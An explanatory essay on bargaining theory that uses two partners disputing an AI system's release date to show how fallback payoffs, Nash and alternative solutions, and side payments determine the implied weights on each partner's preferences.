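# How fallback payoffs weight each partner's preferences when no binding contract settles a joint decision

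## What a non-binding agreement leaves open

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that deals with parties who want to work together but disagree about the terms. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives examples ranging from married couples dividing chores to governments negotiating tariffs. When an enforceable contract already settles the matter, there is little left to bargain about. Without one, each partner can compare any proposal with what it would have if the partnership broke down, and that comparison affects how much the joint decision reflects each partner's preferences.

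Economists first studied the problem as bilateral monopoly, in which a single seller faces a single buyer, and Cournot, Bowley, Tintner and Fellner all wrote about it. Nash gave it its modern mathematical form in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) and extended the theory to threats in 1953. Research on contracts that leave things out developed separately. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper to that year's economics prize for Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, traces this research from Ronald Coase's 1937 article on why firms exist, through Oliver Williamson's largely informal work, to the formal model that Hart published with Sanford Grossman in 1986.

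### Payoffs and fallback payoffs

A payoff is a number that records how much a party values an outcome. Nash used the payoffs defined by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which must rank gambles as well as sure outcomes. If a party is indifferent between a sure outcome and a coin toss between two others, the sure outcome's payoff must be halfway between the payoffs of the other two. The zero and the unit of each party's scale can still be chosen freely, so if two parties each get a payoff of 10, we can't tell who is better off unless somebody has put both payoffs on a common scale.

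A fallback payoff is what a party gets if the parties reach no agreement or the partnership ends. The pair of fallback payoffs is the threat point, and a party's gain from agreement is its payoff under the agreement minus its fallback payoff.

Muthoo's example of a house sale shows the least a fallback can do, which is to narrow the range of prices both sides will accept. Aruna will sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. Suppose that if the talks collapse, Aruna will find another buyer and make a profit of £3,000, while Mohan will find another house and come out £7,000 ahead. Aruna will then refuse anything under £53,000, and Mohan anything over £63,000. This halves the price range, even though the house is still worth the same to each of them today.

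### The release date

Two partners, E and C, have built an AI system together. E wants to release it now and C wants to wait 12 months. If they release it after x months, E loses x² and C loses (12 − x)², measured in the same unit. A loss is a payoff with the sign reversed, and the numbers are illustrative. Because of the squaring, each further month away from a partner's preferred date adds more to that partner's loss than the month before. E's first month of waiting adds 1 to its loss, and its twelfth adds 23.

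The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no party can gain unless another loses. Every release date from 0 to 12 months is on it, but release after 14 months is not, since both partners would prefer 12. So if E and C agree only to choose a date on the frontier, they still have the whole year to choose from.

To describe where in that year they end up, give C's loss a weight w and E's loss the remaining 1 − w, and ask which date makes the weighted sum smallest:

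(1 − w)x² + w(12 − x)²

The derivative with respect to x is 2(1 − w)x − 2w(12 − x), which simplifies to 2x − 24w. It equals zero at x = 12w, and the second derivative is positive, so this date is the minimum. The delay in months is therefore 12 times C's weight. A partnership that releases after 3 months has acted as if C's losses had a weight of one quarter.

| Release after | E's loss | C's loss | C's implied weight |
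|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 | 144 | 0 |
| 3 months | 9 | 81 | 1/4 |
| 6 months | 36 | 36 | 1/2 |
| 9 months | 81 | 9 | 3/4 |
| 12 months | 144 | 0 | 1 |

That number is the implied weight, which is the weight a party's payoff would need in a weighted sum for the bargained decision to maximise that sum (or, with losses, to minimise it). Nobody needs to have chosen it or thought in terms of weights. Economists who study households call these Pareto weights. In *Collective models and the marriage market* (2022), they depend on prices, income and other factors that shift power between the partners.

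The simple link between date and weight depends on the common unit chosen for losses and on the squaring. If C's losses were measured in a unit half the size, every figure for C would double, and a 3-month delay would imply a weight of 1/7 for C instead of 1/4. Without the squaring, each month would add the same loss (E losing x and C losing 12 − x), and the weighted sum would be smallest at 0 or 12 months unless the weights were equal, in which case every date would tie. Observed delays of 3 months and 9 months would then both imply a weight of one half.

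If each partner's loss from breakdown is 100, E will accept any delay up to 10 months, because 10² = 100, and C will accept nothing earlier than month 2. If C then finds another use for its share of the work, and its loss from breakdown falls to 36, it will accept nothing earlier than month 6. This raises the lower limit on C's implied weight from 1/6 to 1/2 and leaves the upper limit at 5/6. Predicting a single date within the range requires a bargaining solution, of which Nash's is the best known. Using a single fallback number for each partner also treats outcomes such as divorce and an uncooperative marriage as the same, though they may differ a good deal.

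### Binding, incomplete and non-binding agreements

Suppose E and C signed a contract at the outset, enforceable in court, that fixes release at nine months. The date then stays at nine months even if their fallback payoffs have changed since. Those payoffs may well have influenced the date the partners chose when they signed. But any change to the date now would hurt one partner, who can refuse it, at least if no money changes hands.

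Perhaps more often, the partners have an enforceable contract that covers cost shares and ownership but not release. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, argues that the critical question about such an incomplete contract is who has the right to decide what it leaves out. He calls this the residual control right and says it belongs to the asset's owner. An incomplete contract therefore still determines what happens when talks fail. If E alone owns the system, E can release it at once. C then loses 144, and E has little reason to wait unless it needs something else from C. If release requires both signatures, the system is not released when talks fail.

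The remaining possibility is a non-binding agreement, in which E has promised C, in an email or a memorandum that no court will enforce, that it will wait nine months. Partners who find a gap in a contract can sometimes close it with an enforceable amendment. If they have only promises, the release date stays open until the system is out, however often they agree on one.

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash used "cooperative" for parties who can agree on an enforceable joint plan. His theory therefore fits partners filling a gap in a contract better than it fits partners exchanging promises. Applying it to promises also requires explaining why each partner would keep to the plan when nobody can enforce it (that is, what makes the agreement self-enforcing).

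### Why contracts have gaps

Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, lists the reasons economists usually give for why contracts are incomplete. The parties cannot foresee everything that might happen, writing it all down would cost too much, or a court could not verify the events and actions that the terms refer to.

Hart illustrates the problem with the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but there are many possible impurities and the contract does not define purity. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to supply it. The plant's owner can offer to pay for cleaner coal, but the plant's fallback is to haul coal from elsewhere, which may be very expensive, so the mine's owner can demand a high price for switching.

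Research is even harder to contract for. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that it may be impossible to specify an innovation before it exists, and that a court may be unable to verify its quality afterwards.

A court can enforce a fixed release date, since any judge can count months, but the date might be badly wrong. The right date depends on conditions a judge can't easily check, such as how the system behaves in tests that nobody has designed yet. A contract that said "release when it is safe enough" would give E and C the flexibility they want but leave a court almost no basis for a ruling. Partners who foresee this problem may leave the date out on purpose.

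Tirole raises a serious objection to justifying these models by unforeseen events. The models assume parties who can predict their payoffs, and parties that rational can often write a contract that works without describing the events in advance. For example, a researcher and a user can agree that the researcher will describe a new technique once it is invented, and that the user will then either take it at a preset price or decline and pay nothing. This works only if they can't renegotiate. If they can, and they split the gains from renegotiating equally, a user facing a price above half the invention's value can decline and then bargain the price down to half.

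Eric Maskin and Tirole devised more elaborate contracts, and Hart describes one. The seller announces its cost, and the buyer may challenge the figure. A challenged seller pays a large fine and then faces a test offer that is profitable only if the announcement was a lie. If both parties are rational, the seller tells the truth. Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, Hart knows of no case of anyone using such a clause, and he concludes that real parties are not fully rational. So economists have no agreed explanation of why contracts must have gaps, but Tirole himself thinks almost all of them would agree that actual contracts are incomplete, or at least look it.

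### What a promise can still do

A promise that no court will enforce can still change what the partners do. At a minimum, it gives them one date out of a year of possible ones, so C can plan its testing around month nine.

A party can also lose by breaking it. Governments sometimes make public statements before trade talks so that backing down would lose them support among voters, and in Muthoo's account a party's bargaining power rises with how much it would lose by going back on such a commitment. Suppose E has publicly announced the nine-month wait. Waiting leaves E 81 worse off than releasing today. If breaking its word would leave it 90 worse off through lost customers and staff, E waits. If that loss is only 50, it doesn't. The tactic is risky, though. If E has told its investors "by month three" and C has told its staff "not before month ten", the commitments are incompatible, which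 Muthoo notes can lead to damaging delay or no agreement.

Promises are weakest when the relationship is about to end. In Hart's example, a manager owes an investor $80 and has $40. The project's assets will yield $100 next period if left in place, and the investor can liquidate them now for $60. Both would gain if the investor held off in return for part of the $100. But the project ends next period, when the investor will have no leverage and the manager can keep everything. The investor therefore liquidates, and $40 of value is lost. A promise about a release date could easily have the same weakness if the release is the last thing E and C need each other for. C also can't undo the release afterwards.

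### Fallback, procedure and merit

If both fallback losses stay at 100 and E makes a single final offer that C can only accept or reject, E proposes a little over 2 months, and C accepts because this is slightly better for it than breakdown. If C makes the final offer instead, the result is a little under 10 months. C's implied weight rises from about 1/6 to about 5/6, although neither fallback has changed. An advantage that comes from the bargaining procedure rather than from fallback payoffs is procedural power. Nash set such differences aside by assuming that the two parties are equal in bargaining skill.

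Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, doubt that power over the surplus is separate from power in a breakdown. They imagine two siblings dividing ten euros. A legal fight would waste seven and leave the stronger sibling with two and the weaker with one. The usual method gives each sibling that amount and treats the other seven as a separate problem. Splitting the seven equally brings the totals to 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics object that the stronger sibling would also be stronger in a fight over the seven. That fight would waste four and again leave two and one, so the siblings can safely agree on totals of at least four and two. Repeating this reasoning until nothing remains gives the stronger sibling about 6.67 and the weaker about 3.33.

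The argument is persuasive for siblings who will go on fighting if they don't settle. It is much less persuasive for a shopper in a bazaar who walks to the next stall, and Esteban and Sákovics restrict their theory accordingly. The distinction between fallback and procedure is worth keeping in any case, because different events change them. A new funder for C changes its fallback, while a new rule about who makes proposals at the partners' meetings changes the procedure.

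Neither depends on who is right. C may want 12 months because the tests take that long, or because it is too cautious. The expression (12 − x)² measures only how much C minds a date other than 12 months. When C's fallback loss fell from 100 to 36, C could hold out for a later date, even though nobody had learned anything new about the system. Muthoo similarly observes that a poor country tends to get worse terms in trade talks because it is more eager to sign.

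Good arguments can still move the date by changing a partner's preferences. If C shows E a test result that alarms E, E may no longer want to release now, and x² would no longer correctly describe E's losses. The weight on E's preferences may be the same as before.

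## How fallback payoffs become weights

With fallback losses of 100 each, E and C would both accept any release date from 2 to 10 months. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash gave a rule for picking one date from such a range, called the Nash bargaining solution. It picks the date that gives the largest product when E's gain from agreement is multiplied by C's. Nash wrote down conditions that he expected any agreement between rational parties to meet, then proved that only this rule meets all of them. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, he also derived a solution from a model of the negotiation itself.

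### Nash's problem and his four axioms

Nash defined a bargaining problem as the threat point and the set of payoff pairs that the parties could reach by agreeing. He assumed that both parties are highly rational and that each knows the other's tastes completely, so E knows exactly how much C dislikes an early release. The parties may also agree on a gamble. E and C could toss a coin between releasing now and releasing after 12 months, which would give each an expected loss of 72. Releasing after 6 months gives each a loss of only 36, so they have no reason to toss the coin. But allowing gambles makes the set of payoff pairs convex, as Nash's proof requires, meaning that any pair on the straight line between two possible pairs is also possible.

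*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a survey by Kıbrıs (2008), sets out four conditions, or axioms, and only the Nash solution satisfies all four.

Pareto optimality means that the parties always settle on the Pareto frontier. This rules out a breakdown whenever both could gain from agreeing, which is a strong assumption, since real talks do break down.

Symmetry means that the parties gain equally if the problem looks the same after they swap places. This rules out favouring E because of who E is, as well as any difference in procedural power. When both fallback losses are 100, swapping E and C only reverses the calendar around month 6, so symmetry and Pareto optimality give release after 6 months without any need to multiply the parties' gains.

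Scale invariance means that changing the zero or the unit of a party's payoffs doesn't change the agreement. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) gives the usual reason, which is that the original unit had no meaning, so the rescaled numbers describe the same problem. This axiom rules out any argument of the form "this matters more to me than it does to you". Nash didn't list it as a separate assumption because he had already defined payoffs without fixing their unit.

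Under the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives, removing options that the parties would not have chosen should not change their choice, provided the threat point stays the same. Suppose E and C would choose month 6 when every date is possible, and a customer then insists on release by month 8. Month 6 is still available and the threat point has not changed, so they should still choose month 6. Economists dispute this axiom more than any of the others.

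Nash could have used a weaker axiom than Pareto optimality. He couldn't simply have dropped it, because a rule under which talks always fail meets the other three axioms. But Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, proved that individual rationality can replace it. The argument needs only the condition that each party does better than its fallback. To see why this is enough, suppose a rule picked gains of 10 and 10 when 11 and 11 were also possible. If every possible gain is multiplied by 10/11, scale invariance requires the rule to pick about 9.1 and 9.1. But the smaller problem contains only gains that were possible before, including 10 and 10, so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to pick 10 and 10 again. The rule therefore can't satisfy both axioms.

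### From the product to the weights

Write a for E's gain and b for C's. The product ab is largest at the same date as its logarithm, log a + log b, which is how *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) restates the problem. When a rises by a tiny amount, log a rises by that amount divided by a. At the best date a tiny shift in either direction no longer raises the total, so

(change in E's payoff)/a + (change in C's payoff)/b = 0

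A weighted sum of the two payoffs reaches its maximum under the same condition if E's weight is proportional to 1/a and C's to 1/b. Scaling the weights so that they add up to 1 gives C's implied weight:

w = (1/b) / (1/a + 1/b) = a / (a + b)

With two parties, each one's implied weight equals the other's share of the total gain, so the party with less to gain from the agreement has the larger weight.

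*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that every point on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum of the partners' payoffs, so some weights fit any decision on the frontier. The slope of the frontier at that point gives the weights. The Nash solution also explains why the partners end up at one point and not another, using their fallback payoffs.

At month 6, with fallback losses of 100, both gains are 64 and both weights are 1/2. Suppose E now finds a company that would take over its share of the work, so its fallback loss falls to 34. E would then rather break up than wait 6 months, since waiting would mean a loss of 36. The product of the gains is now largest at month 4, where E's gain is 34 − 16 = 18, C's is 100 − 64 = 36, and the product is 648. It is about 604 at 3.5 months and 602 at 4.5. E's implied weight is 36/(18 + 36), or 2/3, and C's is 1/3.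 The delay is still 12 times C's weight, as in the earlier rule.

Comparing months 5 and 4 shows why a better fallback has this effect. With E's new fallback, moving the agreement from month 5 to month 4 doubles E's gain from 9 to 18 and cuts C's by less than a third, from 51 to 36, so the product of their gains rises. With E's old fallback, the same move would have raised E's gain only from 75 to 84, and the product would have fallen.

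| E's fallback loss | Release after | E's gain | C's gain | E's implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 months | 64 | 64 | 1/2 |
| 61.4 | 5 months | 36.4 | 51 | 7/12 |
| 34 | 4 months | 18 | 36 | 2/3 |
| 15.3 | 3 months | 6.3 | 19 | 3/4 |

C's fallback loss is 100 in every row. As E gets more of what it wants, its loss under the agreement falls from 36 to 9. Its gain from the agreement still shrinks, because its fallback improves even faster.

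The weights also depend on the size of both partners' fallback losses, as well as the difference between them. A given difference matters less when both losses are large. If losses of 34 and 100 each rise by 100, the difference is still 66, but C's weight rises from 0.33 to 0.42 and the release date moves from month 4 to about month 5.

We can check the formula with Nash's own example, which has no dates. Bill and Jack can swap goods but have no money. Nash assigns each object a payoff for each of them, and the product of their gains is largest when Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the formula gives Jack's payoffs 2.4 times the weight of Bill's. Giving each object to whoever has the higher weighted payoff produces the same swap. With equal weights, Bill would have kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to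 Jack. But any ratio between 2 and 3 produces this swap, so an observer who saw only the swap could infer that range but not the exact ratio. This problem is common when there are only a few discrete options.

Partners who make several decisions together should use the same weights in all of them. Suppose E and C have a second system with the same losses, and agree to release one after 4 months and the other after 6. E loses 52 in total and C loses 100. If they released both after 5 months, E would lose 50 and C 98, so both would be better off. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* argues more generally that parties who act on different weights leave gains from trade unused.

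### Why the axioms lead to the product

The example with E's improved fallback illustrates the proof. By scale invariance, dividing E's gains by 18 and C's by 36 doesn't change the problem. After this rescaling, each partner gains exactly 1 at month 4, for a total of 2. Every other date gives a lower total, such as about 1.92 at months 3 and 5.

The next step uses a larger, symmetric problem in which the partners could reach any pair of gains adding up to 2 or less. In that problem, symmetry and Pareto optimality give each partner a gain of 1. This pair is still available once the pairs that E and C can't actually reach are removed, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives they still choose it. Undoing the division gives gains of 18 and 36, and release after 4 months.

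The factors 1/18 and 1/36 are the implied weights before they are scaled to add up to 1. They make the agreement both equal and efficient, since the rescaled gains are the same size and their total is as large as possible. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, generalized this idea by accepting an outcome as the value of a game only if some rescaling of the players' payoffs makes it both equitable and efficient. On this view, nobody has to compare E's losses with C's before the bargaining starts, because the bargaining produces a rate of exchange between them.

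### Unequal procedural power

Ehud Kalai dropped the symmetry axiom in 1977. As *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* explains, the solution then maximises the product of the gains, each raised to a positive exponent, with the exponents adding up to 1. Kıbrıs interprets the exponents as bargaining power. Here they represent procedural power, since the gains already account for the fallback payoffs. If E's exponent is p, the logarithm of the product is p log a + (1 − p) log b, and the implied weights are proportional to p/a and (1 − p)/b.

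Suppose both fallback losses are 100 again, but E has an exponent of 14/17, or about 0.82. The solution is then release after 4 months, with gains of 84 for E and 36 for C, and weights of 2/3 and 1/3. An outsider who saw this release date couldn't tell whether E had a good fallback or a strong position in the talks. But the two explanations lead to different predictions. If E's advantage comes from its fallback, that advantage disappears when the other company withdraws its offer.

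Kalai also showed that bargaining with unequal exponents is equivalent to symmetric bargaining among more players. E's exponent of 14/17 has the same effect as 14 people with E's preferences bargaining as equals with 3 people who share C's. *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Anbarci and Sun, 2012) connects each choice of exponents to a negotiation procedure, which gives the exponents a firmer basis than a vague idea of toughness.

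When the fallback losses are 100, any date strictly between 2 and 10 months is the solution for some pair of exponents. An analyst who infers the exponents from the date has therefore only restated the date. The asymmetric solution makes a testable prediction only if the exponents come from another source, such as the rules of the meetings, or if they stay fixed while a fallback changes.

Some models let the exponents depend on the fallbacks themselves. *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty II* (2024) considers two parties negotiating a royalty. If the party receiving it has a fallback worth 30% of the total and the other has one worth 10%, the symmetric solution splits the remaining 60% equally, so the first party gets 60% of the total. In one of the paper's variants, each party takes its own fallback as a measure of its bargaining strength and the other's fallback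 as a measure of the other's. The first party then gets 60% of the remainder and ends up with 66% of the total. This counts the fallback twice, which needs justification. It may be right where a strong fallback also makes a party a stronger negotiator, which is close to what Esteban and Sákovics argued about the quarrelling siblings.

### Rescaling and straight-line frontiers

Halving C's unit changes the implied weights, as it did for the 3-month delay, but the chosen date is still month 4. The gains at that date become 18 and 72, and the weights become 4/5 and 1/5 instead of 2/3 and 1/3. The date stays the same because C's smaller weight offsets its larger numbers. Saying that E counts for twice as much as C is therefore meaningless without a common unit. Whatever units are used, E's weight rose when its fallback improved, but the size of the rise depends on the units.

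On a straight-line frontier, a change in a fallback can move the solution without changing the implied weights. Without the squaring, E again loses x and C loses 12 − x. If both fallback losses are 10, the Nash solution is month 6, where each gains 4. If E's fallback loss then falls to 6, E's gain is 6 − x and C's is x − 2. Their product is largest at month 4, where each gains 2. The date moves two months earlier, but the weights stay at 1/2 each.

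The weights stay equal because equal weights fit every date on such a frontier. *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty II* gives the matching formula for a sum of money, in which each side's share is one half plus half the amount by which its own fallback exceeds the other side's, with both fallbacks expressed as fractions of the sum. Procedural power doesn't change the weights either. With an exponent of 3/4, E would get 3 of the 4 units of total gain and the date would be month 3, but 3/4 divided by 3 equals 1/4 divided by 1, so the weights would still be equal. Side payments in money tend to produce a frontier like this, and any effect of fallbacks would then appear in the division rather than in the weights.

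### Other solutions on the same numbers

The Nash solution has two well-known alternatives. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced one of Nash's axioms. Their rule gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could gain from an agreement the other would still accept. With E's fallback loss at 34 and C's at 100, the best date for E that C would accept is month 2, where E gains 30. The best date for C that E would accept is just after month 5.8, where C gains about 61.9. The rule selects about 4.04 months, where each partner gets 59% of its maximum gain.

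The equal-gains solution, which economists often call egalitarian, gives each party the same gain over its fallback. It belongs to a family of rules from Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977). Setting the partners' gains equal, 34 − x² = 100 − (12 − x)², gives 24x = 78, so they release after 3.25 months. The table also includes a rule that ignores fallbacks and minimises the unweighted sum of the two losses.

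| Rule | Release after | E's gain | C's gain | C's implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 3.25 months | 23.4 | 23.4 | 0.27 |
| Nash | 4 months | 18 | 36 | 0.33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 4.04 months | 17.7 | 36.6 | 0.34 |
| Smallest plain sum of losses | 6 months | −2 | 64 | 0.50 |

The last row shows what goes wrong with fixed weights. Month 6 is the best date if both partners always count equally, but E would be better off leaving. The first three rules all started from month 6 when the fallbacks were equal, and all move to an earlier date when E's fallback improves. The disagreement between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky amounts to about one day here, while equal gains brings the release forward by another three weeks. (The formula based on 1/gain applies only to the Nash solution. Under equal gains it would give C a weight of 1/2, whereas the date implies 0.27.)

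The equal-gains rule requires a common unit. If C's figures double, the equal-gains date moves from 3.25 to about 2.7 months, although nothing about C has changed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky date does not change, because C's gain and maximum gain both double. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) mistakenly describes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as giving up scale invariance, which Kıbrıs lists among the solution's defining axioms.

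A party's attitude to risk matters more than the unit used to measure its payoff. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. The candidate wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one. If both are neutral towards risk, every rule above that uses fallbacks gives a tariff of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the candidate instead dislikes risk, with a payoff equal to the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to 0.33 under the Nash solution and 0.38 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Under both rules, a party does worse the more it dislikes risk, even if its fallback stays the same.

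This gives the candidate a reason to hide its caution. If it can convince the Union that it is neutral towards risk, the Nash tariff goes back up to 0.5. So parties in a negotiation may misreport their payoffs, and implied weights calculated from those reports could be wrong.

### The disputed axiom

Any rule that chooses the highest score on a fixed formula satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, since removing lower-scoring options can't change which one scores highest. The axiom therefore treats E and C together as one consistent decision-maker. The objection is that two people bargaining, unlike one person choosing, may care about what each has given up, which depends on what each could have hoped for. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) studies rules that may select several outcomes, and uses a 1959 axiom of Kenneth Arrow's as the version for sets.

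Suppose E and C, with fallback losses of 34 and 100, learn that they must release by month 4.5 or lose their main customer. Under the Nash solution, they still release after 4 months. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, C's maximum gain falls from 61.9 to 43.75, and the release date moves from 4.04 to about 3.65 months. E could defend the change by arguing that month 4 was a real concession when C hoped for almost 6 months, but is now close to the latest date C could get.

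Nash replied that if two rational people would agree that month 4 is a fair bargain when all dates are open, they should also be willing to promise each other not to consider dates after 4.5, since month 4 would still be available. That promise leaves them with exactly the smaller problem, so the answer should be the same. This is convincing when the partners drop the late dates themselves, but somewhat less so when a customer drops them, because C may have been using those dates to justify its position. Still, the deadline hasn't changed what either partner would get by walking away. If a demand's force comes only from fallbacks, E has no new way to make C accept an earlier date.

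Adding an option creates a harder case for Nash. Suppose E and C have three possible plans, with gains for E and C of 0 and 100, 75 and 75, or 100 and 0, and can also choose between them by lot. The Nash solution gives each 75. They then discover a plan that gives E 100 and C 70. For any given gain to E, C can now get at least as much as before. But the new plan has the largest product of gains, so the Nash solution selects it, and C's gain falls from 75 to 70. Kalai and Smorodinsky's replacement axiom, which Kıbrıs calls individual monotonicity, rules out such a loss, and their solution gives each partner about 77.

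A defender of Nash can answer that if C were brought back up to 75, E would lose about 17 out of 100, while C would gain only 5 on top of 70. That explains why the product falls, but C would still have a reason to keep quiet about the new plan if it were the one to discover it.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has a similar problem. If the customer in the deadline example lifts its deadline, dates after month 4.5 become possible again, and E's gain falls from about 20.7 to 17.7 only because C's highest possible gain has risen. Equal gains is the only one of the three solutions under which a new option never hurts either partner, as long as the fallbacks stay the same. To use it, though, E and C would first have to agree on how to compare one partner's losses with the other's.

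## Side payments and the joint decision

So far E and C could bargain only over the release date, so E could get a better deal only if they released earlier. E can also get a better deal through a side payment, which is money or another transferable benefit that one partner gives the other in exchange for a decision. If the partners can pay each other freely and value money alike, they choose the date with the smallest total loss, and their fallback payoffs affect only who pays whom and how much. This is the main limit on the claim that fallback payoffs weight the partners' preferences.

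### Why the date stops moving

The argument needs five premises:

1. Each partner has enough money to pay whatever the deal requires.
2. No law or convention stops them from paying.
3. Every change of date has a price for each partner, and the price doesn't depend on how rich that partner is.
4. Each partner knows the other's losses and fallback payoff.
5. A court will enforce both the date and the payment.

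Payoffs are transferable when one partner can give up a unit and the other gains exactly one, whatever date they choose. They are non-transferable when E and C can change each other's payoffs only by moving the date.

Losses here are measured in money. Without side payments, E and C, whose fallback losses are 34 and 100, would settle on month 4. Waiting until month 6 would cost E another 20 and save C 28. C can pay E 24 for the extra two months, which leaves each of them 4 better off. A similar offer exists at every date except month 6, where the total loss reaches its minimum of 72. By this reasoning, which does not use the fallback losses, partners who never pass up a deal that helps both will release after 6 months.

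Fallback payoffs affect the size of the payment. E loses 36 by waiting 6 months and would lose 34 in a breakdown, so E needs a payment of at least 2. C loses 36 by waiting and would lose 100 in a breakdown, so C would pay up to 64. Waiting reduces their combined loss from 134 to 72, and the Nash solution splits this gain of 62 equally, giving each partner 31. C therefore pays E 33, which leaves E with a net loss of 3 and C with a net loss of 69.

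| E's fallback loss | Date without payments | Date with payments | C pays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 months | 6 months | 0 |
| 61.4 | 5 months | 6 months | about 19 |
| 34 | 4 months | 6 months | 33 |
| 15.3 | 3 months | 6 months | about 42 |

C's fallback loss is again 100 in every row. As E's fallback improves, E gets more money instead of an earlier date, and both implied weights stay at 1/2.

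Under the Nash solution, side payments reduce C's gain from 36 to 31 and raise E's from 18 to 31. C would rather have month 4 without paying than pay 33 for month 6. Under the equal-gains rule, however, payments would raise both partners' gains from 23.4 to 31.

Fallbacks still determine whether the partners agree at all. If their fallback losses add up to less than 72, no payment can make both of them better off than splitting up. But payments can make some deals possible when no date would suit both partners. With a fallback loss of 4, E would accept nothing after month 2 without a payment, and with a fallback loss of 81, C would accept nothing before month 3. With payments, they can agree on month 6 and share a gain of 13.

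### Coase's argument

Economists know this reasoning from Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which considers a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops. In Galiani's retelling in *AI at Your Side*, each steer does $100 of damage. If the rancher must pay for the damage, he keeps three steers. If he owes nothing, he would like to keep more, but a fourth would earn him only $50 and a fifth nothing, so the farmer gladly pays him to give both up. The herd is three steers either way.

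Ownership of the AI system works the same way. If E owns the system and can release it at once, the fallback losses are 0 for E and 144 for C. When side payments are possible, C pays E 72 and they release after 6 months. If C owns it and can hold it back for the full year, E pays C 72 and they still release after 6 months. Without payments, the system would be released on the owner's preferred date.

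Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, separates two claims made under Coase's name. The first is that the parties reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the rights. The second is that they reach the same outcome whoever starts with the rights. E and C's fixed date depends on this second claim, which needs stronger assumptions. George Stigler called the idea a theorem. Coase meant the negotiation story as a convenient fiction and spent most of his article on what happens when bargaining is costly.

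Whether the theorem holds depends on what "costless bargaining" means. If the assumption rules out only time and paperwork, the theorem is false, because bluffs and threats can still prevent a deal. Critics say that ruling out everything that could stop a deal makes the theorem true by definition. Medema accepts a broad definition and treats the theorem as a benchmark that no real situation fully meets. For E and C, it matters which of the five premises fails, because the consequences differ.

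### Too little money

If C can pay only a limited amount, then under the Nash solution C pays all of it and the partners change the date to make up the shortfall.

| Most that C can pay | Release after | E's gain | C's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 18 | 36 |
| 10 | 4.6 months | 22.5 | 35.8 |
| 20 | 5.2 months | 26.6 | 34.3 |
| 33 or more | 6 months | 31 | 31 |

So E's better fallback again moves the date towards the one E wants, and the less C can pay, the further the date moves. It would make no difference here if E were short of money, because E is the one being paid.

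C might be able to borrow the money for the payment. Medema points out that when the parties bargain over wealth, the deal creates more wealth than the payment uses up, so a borrower can repay the loan. That works if C wants the delay because an early release would reduce its sales or lead to lawsuits, but not if C's staff simply think an early release would be wrong, since the delay then brings in no money to repay the loan.

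Even a partner that can afford the payment may value each remaining unit of money more as its funds run down. Economists call this an income effect. It makes C buy less delay, and it may make E, which is getting richer, ask more for each month. Both reactions move the date towards E's preference. Hurwicz (1999) argued that the outcome is the same under every assignment of rights only if there are no income effects, although Medema notes that later work found some exceptions. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) explains that, with income effects, different starting rights can lead to different outcomes that are all efficient. Coase thought these effects were normally too small to matter, which seems reasonable for a large company making a small payment but much less so for a start-up.

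A fixed difference in how the partners value money changes the efficient date but does not make it depend on the fallbacks. If a unit of money always matters three times as much to C as to E, the efficient date is month 3 instead of month 6.

### Forbidden payments

Drug companies have bargained over release dates both with and without side payments. A brand-name manufacturer sues a generic rival for patent infringement, and the two settle on a date when the generic may go on sale. Their fallback is a court ruling.

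Edlin, Hemphill and colleagues explain in *The Actavis Inference* (2015) that the two firms together earn the most if the generic stays off the market until the patent expires. If the brand can pay the generic to wait, the firms disagree only about the size of the payment, which is larger when the patent is weaker. The fallback then affects the size of the payment but not the length of the delay, as in the case of E and C.

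Without a payment, the generic's chances in court affect the entry date. *Pay-for-Delay* (2010), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission, assumes that settlements without payments tend to reflect the strength of the patent. It found that settlements with payments kept generics off the market nearly 17 months longer than those without, on average, weighted by sales. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, but the settlements covered different drugs, so the payments may not explain all of it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The government quashes a nasty stunt used by Big Pharma* (2019), the head of Cephalon boasted that its deals had won six more years of patent protection for the narcolepsy drug Provigil.

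These deals minimise only the firms' total loss, and the FTC estimated that they cost American consumers $3.5 billion a year. In 2013 the US Supreme Court held that such payments can violate antitrust law. Two years later, the FTC found that only 5 of 170 settlements combined compensation with delayed entry, not counting those where the only compensation was a small sum for legal fees.

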